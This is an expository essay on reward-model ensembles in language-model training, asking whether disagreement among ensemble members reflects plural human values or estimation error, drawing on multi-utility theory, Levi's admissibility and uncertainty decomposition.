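# Reward-model ensembles as sets of admissible value functions: when disagreement marks plural values and when it marks estimation error

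## Sets of value functions and ensembles of reward models

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI assistant's response to a prompt, and the score is meant to track how much people would prefer that response. Developers use these scores to train language models and to pick the best of several answers. Several reward models trained for the same task form an ensemble, and its members sometimes rank the same two responses in opposite ways. Decision theorists have long used sets of value functions to describe people or groups whose values settle some comparisons and leave others open. The question here is whether an ensemble can serve as such a set, in which case disagreement among its members marks a question on which human values are divided. Otherwise, the disagreement may show only that the models are inaccurate.

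MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses to user prompts, contains a good test case for what it would mean for a set of value functions to leave a comparison undecided. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response takes 356 words to work through a numbered list of factors, from style to personal preference. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Four annotators judged each pair, and they disagreed on this one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgments and, in *Diverging Preferences*, classified the disagreement under verbosity, one of several causes in their taxonomy.

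### Incomplete preference and the unanimity rule

In a made-up example, one value function rewards thoroughness and scores a long answer 7 and a short one 4, while another rewards economy and scores them 3 and 6. The unanimity rule ranks response A above response B only if every function in the set scores A higher, so if the set contains both of these functions, the rule ranks neither answer above the other. Economists call preferences that leave some pairs unranked "incomplete".

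A gap differs from a tie because, if the two answers were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better answer. Suppose correcting a typo in the long answer raises its score by half a point on both functions. The scores are now 7.5 against 4 on one function and 3.5 against 6 on the other, so the comparison is still undecided, even though both functions score the corrected long answer above the uncorrected one.

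The functions in a set may belong to one person or to many. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, gives the example of a car buyer comparing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Another of his examples is public policy, where economists commonly rank one option above another only if everyone concerned judges it better. Both cases have the same formal structure.

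How general is the structure? Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, answered this with what economists call the expected multi-utility theorem. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. In the version for finitely many outcomes, which Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, set out, a preference has to satisfy four conditions:

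- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking as it was.
- Continuity: a ranking that holds all the way along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit.

These are nearly the standard axioms of expected utility. The missing one is completeness, the demand that every two lotteries be comparable. The theorem states that a preference satisfies the four conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

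p is weakly preferred to q ⇔ E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average utility that p yields according to u. If the preference happens to be complete, one function is enough and the theorem reduces to ordinary expected utility. (The theorem works with "at least as much" where the unanimity rule above has "higher". For reward models, which almost never give two responses the same score, the difference hardly matters.)

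The result suits language models rather well, because a model's behaviour on a prompt is a lottery over responses, and responses are finite strings of text, of which there are at most countably many. Leonetti proved that the representation holds for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes whenever the set of all outcomes is countable, and that it can fail when that set is uncountable.

The set U in the theorem is unique only in a loose sense. The preference stays the same if we multiply a member by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include weighted averages of existing members. So the number of functions on each side of a comparison has no meaning in the theorem. Whether a set splits nine to one or five to five on the necklace answers, the incomplete preference leaves them undecided.

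The equivalence also runs in both directions, so applying the rule to any set of utility functions, even ten neural networks with random weights, gives a preference that satisfies all four axioms. The theorem therefore guarantees that an ensemble yields a well-behaved incomplete preference, but not that anyone has that preference.

### Value functions that remain permissible

A person with incomplete preferences has not ranked some options against each other, so their preferences don't settle which one they may choose. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1986) argued that people often have to choose before they have balanced their competing values, and that a rational act need not be optimal so long as it is what he called admissible.

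Levi began from value commitments, which are moral principles, professional duties, loyalties or tastes that restrict how a person may evaluate the options. In an example from the book's chapter *Value Structures*, Jones owes Smith money and accepts a duty to repay it. The duty places both paying in cash and paying by check above not paying. It imposes no ranking between cash and check, which Levi distinguishes from ranking them equally. Jones's commitments as a whole leave a set of permissible ways to evaluate the options. In the chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge*, Levi calls an option V-admissible if at least one of those permissible ways ranks it best. Jones may therefore pay in cash or by check, but he may not default.

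From here on, an admissible set is one in which each function is permissible to act on and none has a claim to be the correct one. With two options, this definition agrees with the unanimity rule, since either option may be chosen when the functions disagree. With three or more, the definition and the rule can permit different options, which matters when an assistant is choosing among many responses.

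Levi's view of what permissible functions are also bears directly on reward models. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on a war policy. They value the possible outcomes alike but assign them different probabilities, so their expected utilities for staying, leaving or withdrawing in phases differ. If they want to deliberate without begging the question against each other, Levi thinks, they should treat both expected utility functions as permissible to maximise and neither as the only permissible one. He denies that either function is true or false.

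Levi argues that George and Tony would no longer be suspending judgment between two probability functions if they gave one a weight of x and the other a weight of 1 − x, as if one were right and they were unsure which. The weighted average is itself a probability function, and coherence would commit them to this third function. He thinks the same reasoning applies to expected utilities, and elsewhere he extends it to judgments of value.

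In the necklace example, weights of 0.6 on the thorough function and 0.4 on the economical one give the long answer an average of 5.4 and the short one 4.8, so the long answer ranks higher. With equal weights, both answers average 5, and correcting a single typo is enough to break the tie. Either weighting removes the gap. Anyone who accepts the probabilities attached to a set of functions can replace the set with one function, their weighted average.

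### Reward models, ensembles and posteriors

Reward models come from a more practical need. Nobody can hand-score every response a language model might give, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a network to extend them. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. The usual training method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of each label to the reward margin, the score of A minus the score of B:

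P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, a margin of 1 to about 73 per cent, and a margin of 3 to about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The formula uses only margins, so adding the same constant to every score on a prompt does not change the probabilities.

Developers can use the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they adjust the language model to produce responses with higher reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In best-of-n selection, they leave the language model unchanged, sample n responses and show the user the one with the highest score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) mentions policy optimisation and reranking, the general names for these two methods, among the reasons reward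 models remain central to training after the first stage. Both methods amplify the effects of the reward model's scoring, including its errors.

The standard method turns labels that usually come from many annotators into a single number per response. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) calls this aggregation. If the four annotators had split two against two on the necklace answers, the margin that best fits those labels alone would be zero, compared with about 1.1 for a split of three against one. Zero is also the margin that would fit four people who each found the answers equal and flipped a coin. A single reward model cannot separately record that some people firmly prefer one answer and others firmly prefer the other.

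An ensemble of reward models seems to offer a set of value functions. Its members may differ in the random seed, the training data, the underlying language model or the layers that developers add on top. Even very similar members can give different scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models independently on the same preference data with identical settings. The models' scores for one short, factual response about who created Superman varied widely. Some of this spread may be harmless, because training on comparisons does not fix the overall level of the scores, and shifts in that level cancel when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Still, the spread seems unlikely to reflect a division in human values, since the response was factual and the models were trained on the same data with the same settings.

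Bayesian inference can also produce a set of reward functions. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what seems plausible before any labels come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the labels to give a posterior, which puts more probability on functions that fit both. Each posterior sample is one function drawn from that distribution. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give an example in which a person has one hidden utility function over a range of options and a machine is given eight of the person's pairwise preferences. Many different curves are compatible with those eight, and the paper plots ten samples of them. With thirty preferences, the posterior mean generates the same preferences as the hidden function. Its shape still differs,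 because comparisons without noise determine a utility function only up to transformations that keep the order.

The samples in that example are rival guesses at one thing. In the next example from the same work, the person holds two utility functions at once and, when shown a pair of options, may keep both. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on the two functions, and another scores 9.1 and 8.88. Each option scores higher on one function, so the person keeps both. The machine must learn the pair of functions from such choices, and its posterior is a distribution over pairs. The width of the distribution around each function reflects missing data, so it narrows as the machine observes more choices. The difference between the two functions reflects the person's values, so it remains however many choices are observed. An ordinary ensemble has no built-in way to separate these two sources of disagreement.

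### Reading an ensemble as an admissible set

The proposal is to train several reward models, treat each as a permissible way to value responses, and apply the unanimity rule. If every model scores response A above response B, the assistant may take A to be better. If the models disagree, the comparison is undecided and the assistant should not settle it alone. It might ask the user, offer both responses, or pass the choice to a person.

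This method is attractive partly because many training pipelines already include ensembles, so it needs few extra resources. The multi-utility theorem also guarantees that the resulting ordering is coherent. And the method would let an assistant notice that the necklace question has no one best answer length, which a single score tends to hide.

People who build ensembles have mostly treated disagreement between the models as ignorance rather than as a sign of plural values. According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), earlier work used disagreement to penalise uncertain rewards while training a language model and to choose which comparisons to send to annotators. Buying more labels for a disputed pair makes sense if they would settle the disagreement, but much less sense if annotators would stay divided. Banerjee and colleagues formalise the assumption that disagreement is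 ignorance by modelling each reward estimate as one true reward plus zero-mean random noise.

In a second experiment, they asked language models to imitate a diverse population by rating the aesthetic value of a text with an interval, wide if people would disagree strongly and narrow if they would not. They then defined the true reward as the midpoint of the interval and put its width into the same variance term that handles estimation error. This may be a sensible way to train a cautious model, but it is an odd account of taste, because if half of a population loves a poem and the other half hates it, nobody holds the opinion that the midpoint represents.

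*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses small sets of internally consistent reward functions that together account for conflicting human judgments, and the members are meant to disagree. The word "ensemble" therefore now covers both repeated estimates of one target and sets of models that deliberately represent several. Both kinds produce a handful of scores per response, so someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which kind produced them.

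### Four sources of a split

Suppose half the reward models in an ensemble score the long answer about the necklace higher, and half score the short one higher. There are at least four possible explanations for this split.

Some users may want the factors laid out while others want a quick reply. Each group knows what it wants, and the ensemble members have learned both patterns.

A single person's values may also fail to determine which of two options is better. For example, she may care about both thoroughness and her time but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this from the case where a person has a single utility function but cannot tell apart two options with very similar utilities. Both people would decline to choose if they could. Annotators who must pick a winner may pick at random in either case, and the records then look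 the same.

The members may disagree because they were trained on too little data. Perhaps almost everyone who asks a casual question prefers the short answer, but the training set has few pairs that compare a long reply with a short one, so the members extrapolate differently. In that case, more labels of the kind already collected would reduce the disagreement.

Finally, the data may leave new cases undetermined, however many labels of the same kind are added. Suppose that in every labelled pair the longer answer was also the more informative one. A function that rewards length and a function that rewards information would fit those labels equally well, but they would disagree about a long answer that contains no information. Only comparisons in which the longer answer is not the more informative one can separate them. This problem matters in practice because the space of possible responses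 is practically unlimited and, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of evaluators.

The first two situations are cases of value plurality, where the values themselves differ and more data would not remove the disagreement. The last two are cases of estimation noise, which enough relevant data would remove, although for new cases this depends heavily on what counts as relevant. A real split can also involve both, as when users differ over length and the ensemble badly misjudges by how much.

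### Not ruled out, and permissible

Economists have long faced a similar ambiguity. Danan and colleagues give two reasons for allowing incomplete preferences in theories of social choice: individuals may be unable to rank some alternatives, or they may have complete preferences that an outside observer has only partly identified. The same set of utility functions represents both cases, and the paper's aggregation theorem holds in both.

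That is convenient for proving theorems, but the two readings lead to different conclusions about what an assistant may do. If the user's values leave the necklace answers open, an assistant that gives the long one has done nothing wrong. But if the user definitely prefers the short one and the ensemble has failed to learn this, giving the long one is a mistake, even if half of the members rank it higher.

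Levi did allow ignorance to widen a set, which might seem to help the proposal. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* explains that when the evidence about an urn fits several statistical hypotheses, he would let an agent treat all the matching probability functions as permissible. In the chapter *Uncertainty as a Source of Conflict*, he describes a physician who believes abortion is wrong except to save the mother from death or serious physical harm, and who does not know whether the pregnancy will kill her. The physician's commitments do not conflict with each other, but the physician cannot tell which act they require, and Levi counts this too as a source of conflict in how the options rank.

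But in both cases the ignorance is about the world. The physician knows what the commitment is. A reward model's developers, by contrast, can read both necklace answers in full but don't know the standard by which people judge them. Their evidence fits several standards, but that doesn't make all of those standards acceptable. For example, the function that rewards sheer length may fit every label in the dataset, but it would still be absurd to say that an assistant is permitted to pad its answers because one of ten networks scores padded answers higher.

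An ensemble can also omit admissible value functions. It may lack a standard that a minority of users holds, and that an assistant could properly serve, because every member learned from majority labels. The members would then agree on questions where people disagree.

The size of the gap also depends on engineering choices, such as ensemble size, that are unrelated to anyone's values. Suppose every user prefers the short answer and each member independently has a one in ten chance of getting this wrong. Ten members will all choose the short answer about 35 per cent of the time, and fifty will do so about once in 200. With fifty members, the comparison would therefore almost always count as undecided under the unanimity rule, even though every user has the same preference. To count as an admissible set, an ensemble must do more than fit the data. Its splits would have to survive better evidence,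 and each side of a split would have to express values that someone could defensibly act on.

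## How the members are made and how an ordering is read from them

Members of an ensemble can disagree only if developers made them differently in some way. If they all start from the same language model and learn from the same labels, disagreement shows that the ranking depends on some incidental detail of training, such as the order of the examples. It does not show whether the ranking also depends on the language model or the labels, because those were the same for every member.

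### What varies and what stays fixed

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Developers replace its last layer with a small "head" that outputs a single number, then fine-tune the network (train it further) on preference labels.

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five members on the same data with the same settings, so the seed affected only the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. If these members disagree about a ranking, the ranking depends on the starting weights or the order. Each member trained on every label, because using fewer labels made the individual models worse, so disagreement among them cannot show whether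 a ranking depends on a few comparisons.

Resampling gives each member different training data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, separately for each member, and also randomly initialized each member's head. Each member therefore learned from about half of the comparisons, and any two members shared about a quarter of the dataset. But resampling cannot supply comparisons that nobody collected. If the longer answer was also the more informative one in every labelled pair, the same is true in every resample.

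Gleave and Irving suspected that their members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model. They conjectured that staying close to the pretrained model lets developers train with few labels but also keeps the members alike. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), which studied recorded sequences of behaviour rather than text, found that different seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions.

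Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pretrained model itself. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed determined each model's initial weights and the sample of text it saw, since training stopped before one full pass through the corpus. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Disagreement between members with different pretraining seeds can show that a ranking depends on how one language model happened to represent the responses. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed generalised better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed, though their members still share an architecture, a corpus and a set of labels.

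Few developers can afford several pretraining runs, and even several full fine-tuned copies take a lot of memory. If the main network has M parameters and a head has L, then k separate reward models need k(M + L). *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cut this to M + kL by training k heads on one shared network. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, also freezes the language model and trains only its 20 heads. The heads then receive each response as a fixed list of numbers, its embedding z. If two responses have the same embedding, every head must give them the same score, however differently people would judge them.

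Heads trained separately on a frozen model can also end up identical. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, point out that fitting a linear head to fixed embeddings is a convex problem, so different seeds cannot settle in separate local minima. If the developers also add the usual penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, the problem has exactly one solution, and heads that differ only in their seed all converge to it. To keep the heads different, *RewardUQ* uses small two-layer networks and can add a penalty that pulls each one towards its own random starting point. This works, but some of the spread between the members then comes from the strength of that penalty.

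Low-rank adapters are a compromise between separate heads and separate networks. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes W₀a + BAa for an input a instead of W₀a. Each member trains its own B and A as well as its own head, so members can differ slightly in how they represent a response. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that adapters did poorly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards. They first trained the whole shared network on one preference dataset, then gave each member an adapter and trained it on another. Every member therefore started with any errors the shared network had learned in the first round.

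Dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off a random selection of units, and each selection, or mask, gives slightly different scores. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) uses dropout on a language model trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and *RewardUQ* draws 20 masks from a model of this type. Disagreement between masks shows when a ranking depends on a few units in the last layer. It cannot show dependence on the seed, the data or the pretraining, because all the masks come from one training run. The amount of disagreement also depends on the share of units switched off, and *RewardUQ* tried 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

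### A posterior on a linear head

The remaining method replaces a handful of members with a formula. Suppose the score is linear in the embedding, r = θᵀz, and the prior on the weights θ is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ in every direction. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as another Gaussian:

θ | data ≈ N(θ_MAP, H⁻¹).

Its mean, θ_MAP, is the most probable set of weights given the labels and the prior, and is what ordinary training with a penalty would find. The matrix H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from θ_MAP:

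H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, where z⁺ is the embedding of the preferred response and z⁻ that of the other. The factor w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the label, so it is largest, at one quarter, for pairs that the model finds evenly matched. Each pair makes H larger only in the direction in which its two responses differ. The estimated score of a response is θ_MAPᵀz, and the uncertainty of that score is

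u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

This is large when z points in a direction that few labelled pairs cover. In practice, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factors w, because they change whenever the weights do, which would require recomputing the sum each time. Since no w exceeds one quarter, leaving them out reduces u by at least half wherever the data outweigh the prior, so the absolute size of u means little without rescaling.

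In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) apply the approximation only to a head of about 512 parameters. The Hessian H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so it has about 260,000 entries for the head and would have about 5 quadrillion for the whole 70-million-parameter network.

Unlike a seed ensemble, a posterior of this kind includes weights that no training run would have reached. But it keeps the embedding fixed, as ensembles of heads do. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, relax this by putting the posterior on low-rank adapter weights. Their Gaussian is still centred on one trained model, so it cannot show that another seed would have produced a very different one. They suggest fitting a Gaussian around each member of a seed ensemble, which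 covers variation both around each trained model and between seeds.

All of these methods keep the annotators fixed and retain the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single reward function produced all the labels. None of them assigns some members to one group of people and other members to another, as ensembles trained to match vote shares in effect do. If users disagree about the necklace answers, the members might still split on them, but only because the users' disagreement has left the margin close to zero, where small random differences in training can change its sign.

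### Why raw scores cannot be compared across members

Suppose three members score two responses to the same prompt as follows.

| Member | Response A | Response B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

All three members predict that about 62 per cent of judgments will favour response A, although their scores for A range widely, from 1 to 5.

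The members differ only by a constant offset, which the labels leave open. In Eisenstein and colleagues' notation, where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the function

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

fits the labels exactly as well, whatever number C(x) is added for each prompt. More data would not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this situation in general, where several reward functions fit equally well even with unlimited data. In the case of offsets the ambiguity is harmless as long as there is only one reward model, because the best of n responses is the same for every C(x). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that nobody needs to identify the reward function uniquely if all the plausible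 ones lead to the same outcome. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) likewise notes that unlimited comparisons which follow the Bradley-Terry model determine the best behaviour, although they leave an additive constant open.

Combining scores from different members causes problems. Coste and colleagues tested a cautious rule that gives each response its lowest score from any member. In the table, the lowest score always comes from member 1, so the other two members don't affect the result, and wouldn't even if they both ranked B higher by a small margin. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that minimums and medians are meaningless when the members' offsets differ.

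Coste and colleagues also tested subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average score. Offsets can distort this rule's rankings too, though less obviously. If one member scores A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1, both responses have the same average and the same variance, 0.25. Adding 2 to both of the first member's scores changes none of its predictions. The averages are still equal, but the variance is now 2.25 for A and 0.25 for B, so the rule ranks B higher.

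Eisenstein and colleagues' remedy is to add a centring penalty to the training loss, which becomes the average over labelled pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where σ is the logistic function, y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other, and η is a small number, 0.01 in their experiments. (They print the second term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, but their stated aim of pulling the sum towards zero requires a penalty.) Adding a constant to both scores leaves the first term alone and changes the second, which is smallest when the two scores sum to zero. All three members in the table would then score the responses at 0.25 and −0.25, and the apparent disagreement would vanish.

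*RewardUQ* describes centring as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. However, the centring penalty acts only on prompts in the training data, so the members' offsets may drift apart again on new prompts. It is safer to subtract one response's score from the other's within each member before comparing members.

The Laplace posterior has the same problem in another form. Suppose an embedding has two components. The first depends only on the prompt and equals 1 for both responses, while the second is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Since two responses to one prompt never differ in the first component, the labels provide no information about its weight, and H in that direction stays at λ, say 0.01. If the labels have raised H to 25 in the second direction and θ_MAP is (0, 5), the scores are 3 and 2, each with an uncertainty of about 10. But the uncertainty of the margin, √((z_A − z_B)ᵀH⁻¹(z_A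 − z_B)), is only 0.04 because the prompt component cancels. Das and colleagues use the margin's uncertainty to choose which pairs to show to annotators.

### Two tests of a settled comparison

The unanimity rule settles a comparison if every member's margin has the same sign. In the table above, all three margins are 0.5, so A ranks above B.

*RewardUQ* instead gives each response an interval, r ± βu, where r is the average of the members' scores, u is their standard deviation and β is a scaling factor. It counts a prediction as confident only if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. In the table, the averages are 3.0 and 2.5, and both standard deviations are 2. With β = 2, the value *RewardUQ* uses for ensembles of heads, the intervals run from −1 to 7 and from −1.5 to 6.5. They overlap, so the test leaves the comparison undecided, although every member scores A higher. The same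 intervals would allow the probability that people prefer A to be anywhere between 0.06 and 99.98 per cent, although every member's scores put it at 62 per cent.

The interval test goes wrong here because it pairs the lowest score for A with the highest score for B, and these can come from different members. It in effect adds to the set functions that score A as one member does and B as another. The intervals allow a margin as low as −7.5, but no member in the table has a margin near that.

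The interval test is stricter than the margin test when each interval runs from the lowest member's score to the highest. If the intervals do not overlap and A's lies above B's, then A's lowest score is higher than B's highest. Every member therefore scores A higher than B, so the margins all have the same sign and the margin test settles the comparison too. The table shows that the margin test can also settle comparisons that the interval test leaves undecided.

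When intervals are built from standard deviations, whether non-overlap guarantees unanimity depends on the number of members. At β = 2, it does for up to five members but not for 20. Suppose 19 centred members have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of −0.1. The intervals are clearly separated, so the interval test settles the comparison despite the one dissenting member, while the unanimity rule leaves it open. It may be reasonable to overrule a single dissenting member, since it could be a badly trained model. Choosing how many dissenting margins to tolerate is a better way to do this than a test on scores, which is also affected by offsets unrelated to the comparison.

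### Samples and the full consistent set

The unanimity rule applies to every function in the set, but an ensemble contains only a few of the functions that fit the data. In simple cases, every function that fits can be checked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, study rewards that are weighted sums of a few features. For a pandemic policy, these might be the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of the lockdown and the hospital capacity. If the labels contain no errors, each one rules out all the weights that would reverse it. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest margins that the remaining weights give to a new pair. If the two margins have opposite signs, the pair is contested. If they have the same sign, the pair is settled, even if they are as far apart as 1 and 10,000,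 because all the remaining functions agree on the order.

Das and colleagues construct an example that shows how far an ensemble can fall short of this. It has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The margin between the two responses is θ₁ on ordinary prompts and −½θ₁ + (√3/2)θ₂ on one rare prompt. The true weights are α(½, √3/2), with α > 0, so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt. If the labelled prompts are a small random sample, they will probably not include the rare one, and the labels will then give no information about θ₂. When all the labels favour the better response, the best-fitting weight vector of length at most α is (α, 0). Its margin on the rare prompt is −α/2, so it ranks the worse response first.

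Every member that solved this fitting problem would arrive at the same weights, so the whole ensemble would rank the rare prompt incorrectly. But any weights with θ₁ above zero agree with all the labels. Those within the length limit fill half a disc, and the weights in one third of its area rank the rare prompt correctly. If ten members were drawn at random from the half-disc, the chance that none of them ranked the prompt correctly would be less than 2 per cent.

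The full set is harder to define when labels can contain errors, as human labels do. The Bradley-Terry model gives every possible label some probability, so no function is strictly ruled out. A Gaussian posterior likewise gives some probability to weights that reverse any comparison between responses with different embeddings, so requiring unanimity over all of it would leave every such comparison undecided. The set therefore needs a cutoff. One option is to keep only the weights within a distance ρ of θ_MAP, with distance measured by H. The margins in that set run from m − ρv to m + ρv, where m is the estimated margin and v is its uncertainty, so this range can be computed without sampling. Das and colleagues prove that, if their model of the labels is right, a region of this shape contains the true weights with high probability.

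No such formula exists for a large network with every layer fine-tuned, so developers have to rely on samples. If 5 per cent of the functions that fit the data reverse a ranking, five independent draws will all miss them 77 per cent of the time, and ten draws 60 per cent of the time. It takes 59 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. These figures assume independent draws, and trained members probably do worse because similar training runs tend to produce similar functions.

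The number of members therefore also acts as a cutoff. With five independent draws, about 13 per cent of the functions must share a reversal for it to have an even chance of appearing. With ten draws, about 7 per cent must share it. Adding members lowers the threshold, but neither the labels nor the multi-utility theorem determines what it should be.

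## What disagreement between members measures

A large enough ensemble will show many of the rankings that its training left open. Machine-learning researchers usually interpret them by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and enough relevant data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcomes themselves and remains even for someone who knows the right model, as with the next toss of a fair coin. For a reward model, the outcome is the label, meaning which of two responses an annotator picks.

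### Splitting the uncertainty about a label

Take an ensemble of M members, where member m predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability p_m. Let p̄ be the average of these predictions. Let H(p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, which is 0 bits for a certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the usual split, which for two outcomes becomes

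H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, I, is the epistemic part. This remainder is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the parameters. If all members predict the same probability, knowing which of them is right would not change the prediction, so I is zero.

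*RewardUQ* also gives a version with variances, which is easier to work out by hand:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m) + Var(p_m).

When every member predicts 50 per cent, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. The total is also about 0.25 when half the members predict almost 0 per cent and the other half almost 100, but then nearly all of it is epistemic. Disagreement between members therefore estimates only the epistemic part.

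Mutual information is a contested estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question both the entropy measures and the idea that the aleatoric and epistemic parts should add up to the total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several faults of mutual information, including that it changes when every prediction shifts by the same amount. For example, if two members put the probability that A is better at 40 and 60 per cent, mutual information is 0.029 bits. If they put it at 75 and 95 per cent, mutual information is 0.061 bits, although the gap is the same and both members now favour A. So mutual information is about twice as large for the comparison that the unanimity rule settles as for the one it leaves undecided. The variance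 is 0.01 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either. One has to check the signs of the margins to see whether a comparison is undecided.

Like most work on reward models, *RewardUQ* assumes that one fixed reward function sets the probability of each label through the Bradley-Terry model, and that the label is then drawn at random with that probability. Under this assumption, all variation in labels counts as aleatoric, whether annotators make mistakes, change their minds or have different values. Some researchers also add Gaussian noise to the scores, which flattens the logistic curve and pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50 per cent. This noise could represent differences between people, but a large margin with a lot of noise predicts the same probability as a small margin with none, so labels on a single pair cannot distinguish the two.

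### Two populations with the same labels

In population 1, 60 per cent of people have a margin of +2 for response A over response B, and the other 40 per cent have a margin of −2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A about 88.1 per cent of the time and the second about 11.9 per cent. If each label comes from a person chosen at random, the share of labels that favour A is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 ≈ 0.576.

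In population 2, everyone has the same margin, +0.31. Each person mildly prefers A and also picks it about 57.6 per cent of the time. (The margin that matches population 1 exactly is 0.307.)

If nobody labels the pair twice, each label in either population is an independent draw with the same 57.6 per cent chance of favouring A. The labels therefore have the same probability distribution in both populations, and so does any ensemble trained on the pooled labels. No measure of the ensemble's disagreement can distinguish the two populations.

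Now suppose each of five members has its own independently drawn labels. A member that learns only from its labels on this pair ranks B first whenever most of those labels favour B. The table shows what happens as the number of labels grows.

| Labels per member | Chance that a member ranks B first | Chance that all five members agree | Typical spread of the members' margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 29% | 0.4 |
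| 250 | under 1% | 96% | 0.13 |
| 2,500 | under one in a trillion | almost 100% | 0.04 |

These figures hold for both populations. With 25 labels each, the members usually disagree, so the unanimity rule leaves the comparison open even for population 2, where nobody prefers B. With 2,500 labels, they almost always agree on A, so the rule settles the comparison even for population 1, where people are split 60 to 40 and the minority picks B nearly nine times out of ten.

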